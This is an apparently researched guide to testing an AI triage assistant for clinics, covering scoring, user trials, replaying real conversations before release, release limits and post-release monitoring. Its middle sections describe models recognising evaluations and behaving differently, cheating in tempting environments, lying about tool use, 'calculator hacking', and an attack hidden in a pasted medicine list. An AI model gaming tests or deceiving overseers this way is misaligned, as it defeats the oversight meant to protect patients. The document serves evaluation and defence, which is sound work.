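Application B looked worst in field testing, but this is the most fragile result. On the five items that annotators scored at every level, its average was worse in red teaming (3.74) than in field testing (2.88). Field testing came out worse overall because the testers gave the middle rating, which converts to 5.00, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. NIST takes the median of the testers' five item scores, which is also 5.00 and isn't affected by how good the other two scores were. If NIST used the average instead, the field-testing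 score would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46, and red teaming would be application B's worst level.

The testers may still have noticed a real problem. An application that avoids spoilers by saying very little could pass an annotator's check for leaks but annoy someone who wanted to know about the show.

Every item in a branch also counts equally, so breaching a dietary restriction counts no more than giving stale information. In field testing, the item for low-value information scored 7.41 or 7.42 for all three applications. Without it, application A's annotator score at that level would drop from 3.06 to 2.34. NIST says it intends to explore weighting and to add measures of uncertainty. In the pilot, it decided which questions measured which concept after testing had finished, which left more room to pick items that produced a tidy result. It plans to make those decisions while designing the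 evaluation in future.

The scores also draw on a small sample of 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, according to Greenberg and colleagues. NIST states in its *ARIA Program Overview* that it didn't design ARIA for oversight or certification, so a vendor's CoRIx score wouldn't be a safety certificate.

The tree is more useful than its top number. A developer would learn very little from application B's 4.29 alone, but the branches indicate that some testers found the application unhelpful.

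### A trial with 1,298 people

ARIA had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people did better with the applications than without them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial that can make this kind of comparison, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (an earlier version was called *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*).

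Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

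The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did significantly better than the model users at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. The difference between the groups on the course of action could easily have been due to chance. Without a control group, the researchers might have taken the model users' results as modest evidence that the models helped, since guessing among five options would be right only 20% of the time.

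Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could see where the right answer was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text, so part of the loss came before the model had suggested anything useful. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The message about the sugar tablets has a similar weakness, because the patient doesn't know which detail matters.

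More of the loss came after the models had made their suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

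Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. Their answers also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none.

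Scoring partly explains the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it listed any relevant condition, which favoured longer lists. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic and describe it worse. Neither point explains why the control group did better than the people who had a model to help them.

### Newer models and other users

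The models in that trial date from 2024, and most of the newer evidence comes from different kinds of experiment. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), language models had to question a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. GPT Luna 6 was right in 83.9% of cases when it had the full written case and in 47.4% when it interviewed the patient itself. With the interviews conducted by the best-performing model, it reached 56.3%, so better questions recovered about a quarter of the loss. In Bean and colleagues' trial, simulated patients were poor stand-ins for people, so these percentages may not hold for real patients. They do suggest, though, that newer models are still much less accurate when nobody has organised the facts for them.

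*MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared language models with resident physicians on 60 difficult cases, using the same simulated patient. The physicians asked fewer questions but got 48% of the cases right, while the models averaged 27%. The paper cites Bean and colleagues' results as a reason to run interactive benchmarks before expensive studies with people. That seems reasonable for rejecting weak systems early, but a good result with simulated patients would not be enough to skip the studies with people.

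The user's expertise also matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a sensible suggestion. The clinics' nurses are probably more like these students than like the general public, so the clinics shouldn't assume the assistant will fail with nurses because chatbots failed with untrained people. They also shouldn't cite the students' success as evidence about a patient-facing chatbot.

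*The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registered randomised trial in China, would test the general public more directly. It compares people who use DeepSeek with people who use a search engine, and both groups with their own first guesses.

Tests with fixed prompts still find serious errors in newer products, but the format of the prompts can affect the measured error rates. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objects that whoever writes such a prompt has already done much of the triage, and that the required answer format changes how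 the model behaves. The reply recommends measuring the effect of the format, but doesn't conclude that natural conversation would fix the problem. The clinics could measure this effect by sending the same 50 messages once through a test script and once through the real portal.

Fixed prompts can also cover part of what goes wrong in conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises tests that begin after somebody has turned a patient's worry into a clear question. It instead checks whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan, handles uncertainty about urgency and leaves notes that a clinician can use. These would be good scenarios to start with if the clinics' vendor offers a version that writes back to patients.

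### Designing a test with nurses

The clinics want to know whether nurses reach emergencies sooner with the assistant, and what happens to the emergencies it mislabels. They can test this with a practice queue made from old messages, so no patient is waiting while the nurses work.

The fairest comparison is with whatever the nurses did before. If they read messages in order of arrival, each nurse would work through one practice queue in that order and another in the assistant's order. Testers would choose at random which queue each nurse does first, because nurses might be faster on the second queue only from having practised on the first.

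In a test on live work, it may be better to assign whole people or sites to one method. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomised 103 clinical officers, so that each officer used the AI tool with all eligible patients or with none. An officer who switched back and forth could carry the tool's advice over to patients seen without it. The drawback is that one officer's patients form a group, like variants of one message. With a correlation of 0.01 within groups, the 9,347 encounters that the trial analysed would provide about as much information as 4,900 independent ones.

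The clinics should record what nurses do at each step as well as what they think of the assistant. For each emergency, the clinics would log the assistant's label, the message's place in the queue, when a nurse opened it and what the nurse decided. If a nurse opens a correctly placed message within a minute and then dismisses it, a better model won't help. The clinics could also hide a few known emergencies among the messages labelled routine and count how many the nurses find. They should add a questionnaire at the end because it can reveal the nurses' reasons, but judging by application C's users, satisfied people may have missed errors.

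A trial run with two or three nurses will catch confusing instructions. Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots, then rewrote their scenarios to address the participant as "you". The nurses should know they are in a test and agree to it, even if nobody tells them which messages are the hidden emergencies. Under NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, the agency's research protections office must approve any test with users before participants enrol.

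Bean and colleagues recommend moving towards more realistic conditions once a system succeeds with written scenarios. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at that stage. Physicians watched every conversation and could stop it for safety reasons the researchers had set in advance. They stopped none of the 98, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, so it is better evidence that a supervised trial is feasible than that the chatbot improves care.

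### Spending a small budget

If the clinics have 40 hours of staff time for all the testing, they should run fixed scenarios first, because these take little time to repeat and can show that a system is too poor to be worth testing with people. About 10 hours would be enough to choose 60 scenarios from the existing suite, run them through the full system and check the results.

The next 12 hours should go to six nurses, who each spend two hours with the practice queues. If a problem affects one nurse in three, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the six will encounter it. For a problem that affects one nurse in 20, the chance is only about one in four. A group this small is therefore good for finding common problems but nearly useless for estimating how much time the assistant saves.

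Another six hours could go to having three people attack the assistant. A receptionist would be a good choice, since receptionists know how patients exaggerate to get an earlier appointment. One attacker might add "chest pain" to a refill request to jump the queue, and another might hide an instruction to the model inside a pasted medicine list. The remaining 12 hours are for reading the records of all these sessions, which teams easily forget to plan for. If nobody reads them, the clinics will learn only about the failures that the testers noticed.

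If the clinics could afford only two kinds of test, they should drop the attacks. Their assistant can only choose one of three labels, so the most likely harm from an attack is that someone jumps the queue and delays other patients. A chatbot that can look up records and answer patients directly should be tested with attacks, because a single successful one could expose another patient's history. Its developers would need both attackers and ordinary patients to test it before release, and if they can't pay for both, they should give it fewer powers. NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September 2026, outlines the components of this style of evaluation for either kind of system.

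## Replaying real use to forecast failures before release

The clinics' written scenarios cover only failures that somebody thought of, and a capable model may recognise them as tests. Better writing can reduce both problems but not remove them. Developers can avoid much of both by replaying real conversations through a new model before they release it.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness sometimes appears in a model's written reasoning, but sometimes researchers can detect it only by examining the model's internals. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it to psychology experiments, where people may behave differently because they know the test conditions. A model could also gain from behaving differently during a test, for example by behaving well until its release or by hiding an ability that its developers might train away.

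*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show whether the model believed this or what it did next. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

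Suppose an assistant handles 99% of messages correctly when it suspects a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of written scenarios but only 5% of real messages, it will pass 98.6% of the scenarios but handle only 90.5% of real messages correctly. Writing more scenarios wouldn't close this gap, because a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around 98.6%.

The few measurements of this effect give mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested two Anthropic models in a setting designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

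*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction: all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

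Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model scores too well when it suspects a test, and lower its score to compensate. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, a safety lab, saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

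The clinics could measure the effect on their own assistant with an invariance check. They would send 200 real messages through the system twice, adding an obvious clue such as the patient name "Test Patient 14" the second time, and count how many more labels change than usually do between runs.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

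1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
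4. OpenAI adds any important discoveries to its list of misbehaviours, fixes the grading instructions for each one, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders mark real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

Because the users wrote the inputs, nobody has to imagine the circumstances in which a model might fail. Replayed conversations also look like real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional evaluations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

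In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had already been part of, so the result doesn't show whether a new model would detect that another model had written the earlier replies.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), and each of the last three was the subject of a forecast based on its predecessor's conversations. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some concerning forbidden content and others dishonest conduct. Here are four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

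| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that the rate of lying about tools would triple, but it got the direction of change wrong for fabricated facts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a 1.5-fold error means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The average error was higher, at 1.75-fold, as expected when a few forecasts are far off.

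Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. One was OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where a misbehaviour rate changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the six cases the prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on them, so they couldn't show any change. The prompts covered only forbidden content. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

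With only 13 cases, a method that got 12 right could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 64%. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 comparable cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

The other baseline was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation didn't beat this baseline overall. For GPT-5.4, it did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation had the smaller error in eight of 11 cases. The method seems most useful to a developer as a warning that the rate of a misbehaviour is about to change, and less useful when it forecasts little change.

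The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not strictly pre-release predictions. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the model came out, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. Neither set was significantly better than assuming no change.

### The failure it would have caught

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. Their audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release, but they ran the audit afterwards. The result is encouraging because few people would have thought to write a scenario for this behavior. But a single, fairly common failure is little evidence of how many others an audit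 would miss.

Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation should have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates often differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause of the mismatch was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

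### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. A coding agent may edit files and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The files will have changed since the original task, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues used this method to test a candidate model, GPT-5.5, on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents running GPT-5.4. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

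Another model judged the realism by comparing a real continuation with a simulated one and trying to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulator and the judge both ran on GPT-5.4, so they may miss the same flaws, which a stronger candidate might detect.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

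An outside auditor usually can't get a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly picked which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to suggest where an auditor should look more closely, but not to decide which model to buy. Outsiders also can't normally read a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for dishonest conduct rose from 2.5-fold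 to 3.1-fold, although the difference could have been due to chance.

The clinics are outside the company that built the model, but they hold the messages their own patients send. These are better than WildChat, which would be of little use to the clinics because its messages weren't sent to a medical portal.

### Where replay falls short

Very rare failures are the clearest gap. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At the clinics, a failure at that rate would affect one message every 100 days, which is often enough to matter if the message is an emergency. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations.

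Replay also stops after one reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old model and may make no sense after the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns in early experiments. Still, some harms build up over a long exchange, and their forecast for replies that encourage emotional dependence was too low by a factor of three. The missing turns could cause this kind of error, though the researchers don't attribute it to them.

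Old conversations can't show how people will use a new feature or what new users will ask. Even without new features or users, the choice of dates matters. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during those periods. The researchers now think the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts. This gives the clinics a reason to replay last month's messages, and perhaps last winter's if a flu season is coming.

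Privacy limits what a developer can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models, and excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file. Its forecasts are less certain for the groups it left out. If the clinics asked patients for permission and second-language patients refused more often, the replay would underrepresent the group the assistant has served worst. Removing personal details can also change the right answer. The clinics can safely replace a patient's name, but if they delete her age, a nurse may be unable to judge how worrying it is that her chest feels heavy.

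Finally, the method depends on its graders, and OpenAI uses the same ones for the forecast and for the check after release. If the graders never detect some kind of lie, they will count none in the simulation and none in real use, and the forecast for that kind of lie will look perfect. Graders also find some kinds of dishonesty by reading the model's reasoning, which works only while models write their reasoning openly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

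### Which failures to write and which to replay

The clinics should write scenarios for failures so dangerous that they must be tested whether or not they appear in old messages, and for situations those messages don't contain. Replay is better for finding out how often ordinary failures happen and for discovering failures nobody has described.

| Failure | Kind of scenario | Reason |
|---|---|---|
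| Missing a severe reaction to a drug that the clinics prescribe twice a year | Written | A month of messages may include no example |
| Obeying an instruction hidden in a pasted medicine list | Written | Patients may not have tried it yet |
| Mishandling voice messages, a planned feature | Written | No old messages use it |
| Wrong labels on an ordinary day | Replayed | The sample already has the natural mix of messages, so it needs no weighting |
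| A fault that nobody has named | Replayed | Patients supply circumstances that testers wouldn't invent |
| Overlooking a danger sign late in a refill request | Both | Written variants reveal the cause, and replay shows how often it happens |

Suppose the vendor plans to replace the assistant's model in June. The clinics take the previous four weeks of messages, 56,000 in total, and set up a copy of the whole system. The record lookup has to return each patient's record as it stood when the message arrived, because the current record might show that the patient went to hospital with a heart attack the next day. With that hint, almost any model would label the message an emergency.

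The clinics first replay the messages through the old model. If its labels differ from its original ones by more than they usually vary between runs, the copy is inaccurate, and the clinics have to fix it before they can learn anything about the new model.

Then they replay the messages through the new model. Each message needs only one label, so the problem of later turns mostly disappears, although a patient whose message waited too long might have written again. Suppose the two models disagree on 1,400 messages. Nurses can read them all in about eight hours, without knowing which model gave which label. They find the new model right in 900 cases, the old one in 400, and neither in 100. The new model therefore makes 500 fewer errors over the four weeks, or about 18 fewer a day. If the old model mislabels 44 messages a day, the clinics can write down a forecast of 26 a day and check it once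 the new model is in use.

If the clinics read only the messages on which the models disagreed, they will not see any emergency that both models missed. They could also read a random sample of the messages on which the models agreed, but the sample could easily miss a rare failure. The written scenarios check for shared failures more directly. LATE-01, the message about the sugar tablets, will expose an assistant that ignores late symptoms, even if other models ignore them too.

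The clinics can make those scenarios harder to recognise by mixing them into the replayed messages. They could also have a nurse and a separate copy of the new model try to pick out the invented messages.

The nurses should look most closely at the 400 messages that only the old model got right. If 12 of them are emergencies that the new model labelled routine, those errors matter more than hundreds of corrected refill requests. The clinics should also add each of the 12 to the written suite, with the patient's details changed, so that they can test every later version on it.

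## Deciding on release and testing again afterwards

The June replay predicted that the vendor's new model would mislabel 26 messages a day, 18 fewer than the old one. The clinics should write down the limits they will accept before they see results like these, because people who see the results first tend to find them acceptable, especially if the vendor has already booked the installation.

### A limit for each failure

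Each failure mode needs its own limit, because in a combined score a large drop in trivial errors can outweigh a few additional serious errors. Suppose nurses spend 113 hours labeling four weeks of second-language messages and one week of first-language messages from the replay. They find 252 emergencies in the second-language messages and 357 in the first-language messages.

| Failure | Limit set beforehand | New model | Within limit |
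|---|---|---|---|
| First-language emergency missed | Below 5%, with 95% confidence | 6 of 357 | Yes |
| Second-language emergency missed | Below 5%, with 95% confidence | 11 of 252 | No |
| Danger sign overlooked late in a refill request | No failure in 30 runs of each LATE scenario | None | Yes |
| Other message marked as an emergency | At most 40 a day | 15 a day | Yes |
| Wrong label of any kind | At most 44 a day, as now | 26 a day | Yes |

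The second row fails even though 11 misses in 252 cases is only 4.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, and the limit would have allowed six misses. Most of the corrected labels in the last row, which the vendor will point to, are routine messages that the old model called same-day.

Some trade-offs within a single failure mode are unavoidable. If the new model catches 20 emergencies that the old one missed, and misses 12 that the old one caught, a rule against any new miss would keep the worse model in use. The clinics can compare the totals, as long as they do so separately for each language group. They should also read the 12 new misses. If most of them are allergic reactions, the clinics have found a new failure mode that needs its own limit.

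No standard sets the 5% limit. A sensible starting point is how often emergencies waited too long before the clinics had an assistant. If one in ten did when nurses read messages in order of arrival, a 5% limit is an improvement, though the clinics may reasonably want a lower one.

### Gaps in the testing, and release in stages

The clinics should also record what they didn't test and what they will do about each gap. The replayed messages came from May, so they didn't cover flu season. The entry might read: "We haven't tested the system on messages from flu season. From November, a nurse will read 100 random routine messages a day until we have results."

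The clinics don't have to reject the model everywhere if it fails one limit. They could first run it in the background, labeling live messages while nurses keep working from the old queue. Then they could use it at one of their five sites, and after that for all first-language patients, while a nurse reads the 300 daily second-language messages herself, which takes about an hour and 40 minutes. The clinics should keep the old model ready so that they can switch back within minutes.

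A stage is useful only if it lasts long enough to reveal a problem. One site receives about 12 emergencies a day. If the model missed 10% of them instead of 2%, the clinics would have a good chance of noticing within four days, but they would need about a month if it missed 4%.

### Watching live messages

After release, the clinics compare the forecast with what happens. Nurses label a random sample of live messages without seeing the assistant's labels, since a nurse who sees "routine" may be inclined to agree. They should label each message on the day it arrives, so that a nurse who finds a missed emergency can still phone the patient.

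Suppose the vendor has improved the model, and the forecast is now that it misses 2% of emergencies in both language groups. The clinics want to notice if this rises to 4%. The usual formula for the number of labelled emergencies is:

> n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 2% and p₁ is 4%. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 4%. The clinics would therefore need about 390 emergencies. They would expect about eight misses among these at a miss rate of 2% and about 16 at 4%, so they would investigate if they found 13 or more.

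The portal receives 390 emergencies in 6.5 days, but it takes 43 days to receive 390 from second-language patients. Both figures assume that nurses label every message, which takes 11 hours a day and removes most of the reason to have an assistant. A faster plan is to label all second-language messages and one in five of the others. Nurses would then label 640 messages a day, which takes about three and a half hours, and each group would reach 390 labeled emergencies in about six weeks. With two groups checked every six weeks, the clinics should expect roughly one false alarm a year. They would get many more if they ran the same test on the running total every morning.

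Larger changes show up sooner. A rise from 2% to 10% among second-language patients would probably be clear after about 42 emergencies, which arrive in less than five days.

Labelling only the messages that the assistant marked as emergencies would hide every miss, although it would mean labelling only about 75 messages a day. The assistant labels a missed emergency as something else, so it would never be among these messages, and the clinics would count no misses whether the true rate was 2% or 40%. The only clue would be slightly fewer real emergencies among the marked messages. A rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% would cut them from about 59 to 58 a day, while the daily number of emergencies naturally varies by about eight either way.

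Complaints and nurses' corrections have a similar weakness because they cover only messages that somebody looked at again. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops on monitoring expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

### From an incident to a scenario

Suppose in September the sample includes a message from a father asking for a new inhaler for his son. He adds that the boy's skin "pulls in between his ribs" when he breathes. A nurse recognises this as a sign of severe breathing trouble, but the assistant labelled the message routine.

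The clinics first save the message, the boy's record as it stood that day, the queue log, and the versions of the model, instructions and software. Then they write a scenario, LAY-01, for the failure mode "the patient describes a danger sign in everyday words", and ten variants with other danger signs and other wording. They run all eleven on the version that failed. If that version passes LAY-01 every time, the scenario has missed whatever caused the error, and a pass after the repair would not show that the repair worked.

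After the vendor repairs the assistant, the clinics rerun the whole suite along with the new scenarios, because a repair can cause new errors. For example, an instruction to treat any mention of breathing as an emergency would let the assistant pass LAY-01, but it would also put patients with colds at the top of the queue.

The clinics should also withhold some scenarios from the vendor, for example by handing over only five of the ten variants. Otherwise the vendor may fix the examples it has seen without fixing the underlying fault, which is a case of Goodhart's law. Comparing results on seen and withheld scenarios across a whole suite is quite a sensitive way to detect this. If the assistant passes 235 of 240 scenarios that the vendor has seen but only 48 of 60 similar ones that it hasn't, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Withheld scenarios become less useful as the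 vendor learns from reported failures, so the clinics should release some each year and write replacements.

Even then, the repair needs confirming on live messages. If a fault used to appear at random, once a month on average, there is a 5% chance that it won't appear for three months even if the repair failed, so two weeks without it would be almost no evidence that the repair worked.

### The school buses in Austin

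Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repaired a fault in 2025 and validated the repair, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

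Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed the repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations.

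The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes a clearer case from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

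The November repair addressed how the car's software accounted for blocking other vehicles. That software could have passed its tests perfectly and the January mistake could still have happened, because the person the car contacted for help made it. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports another case on 25 March.

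In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

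The query doesn't establish that the software repair failed, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and almost a year has passed since. Even if the repair had halved the rate of incidents, most of them would still have come afterwards. But the broader claim that the cars would now remain stopped for school buses was wrong.

The equivalent for the clinics would be correcting the assistant's labels and then finding that nurses dismiss the correctly labelled messages. The clinics should keep an incident open until live messages show that fewer patients are waiting. Until then, they can narrow what the system does. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into closed freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. Similarly, the clinics could have a nurse read every message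 about a child until LAY-01 and its variants pass.

### When to test again

Some events should lead to new tests whatever the calendar says.

| Event | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the model | Run the whole suite and replay recent messages |
| Changed instructions or tools | Nurses rewrite the definition of an emergency | Run the whole suite |
| New users | A children's clinic joins the network | Write new scenarios and label a sample of the new patients' messages |
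| Drift | Pasted text rises from 1% to 5% of messages | Recalculate the expected failure rate and label a fresh sample |
| Incident | The assistant misses the boy's breathing trouble | Add scenarios, then run the whole suite after the repair |

Skipping the suite is risky even when a change looks unrelated to anything dangerous. Waymo's August release changed how its cars predict other road users' behaviour, and few people would have guessed that this would affect stopping for school buses.

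The clinics may not hear about every change. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues described how hard it is to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A contract can require notice, and a nightly check can show whether the vendor gives it. A program sends the same 50 messages through the assistant, and if more labels change than usual between runs, someone phones the vendor.

Drift in the messages is also easy to monitor because no one has to label them by hand. A program can count how many messages contain long pasted text, how many come from each language group, and how many receive each label. A rise in pasted text from 20 to 100 messages a day would be obvious by the next morning, weeks before the clinics could confirm any rise in missed emergencies. These counts can't show whether the assistant is handling the new messages badly.

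The AI Risk Management Framework recommends periodic retesting but leaves the interval to the organisation. The clinics could run the 50 messages and the counts daily, compare miss rates with the forecast every six weeks, and repeat the hazard analysis once a year.

### What practitioners told NIST

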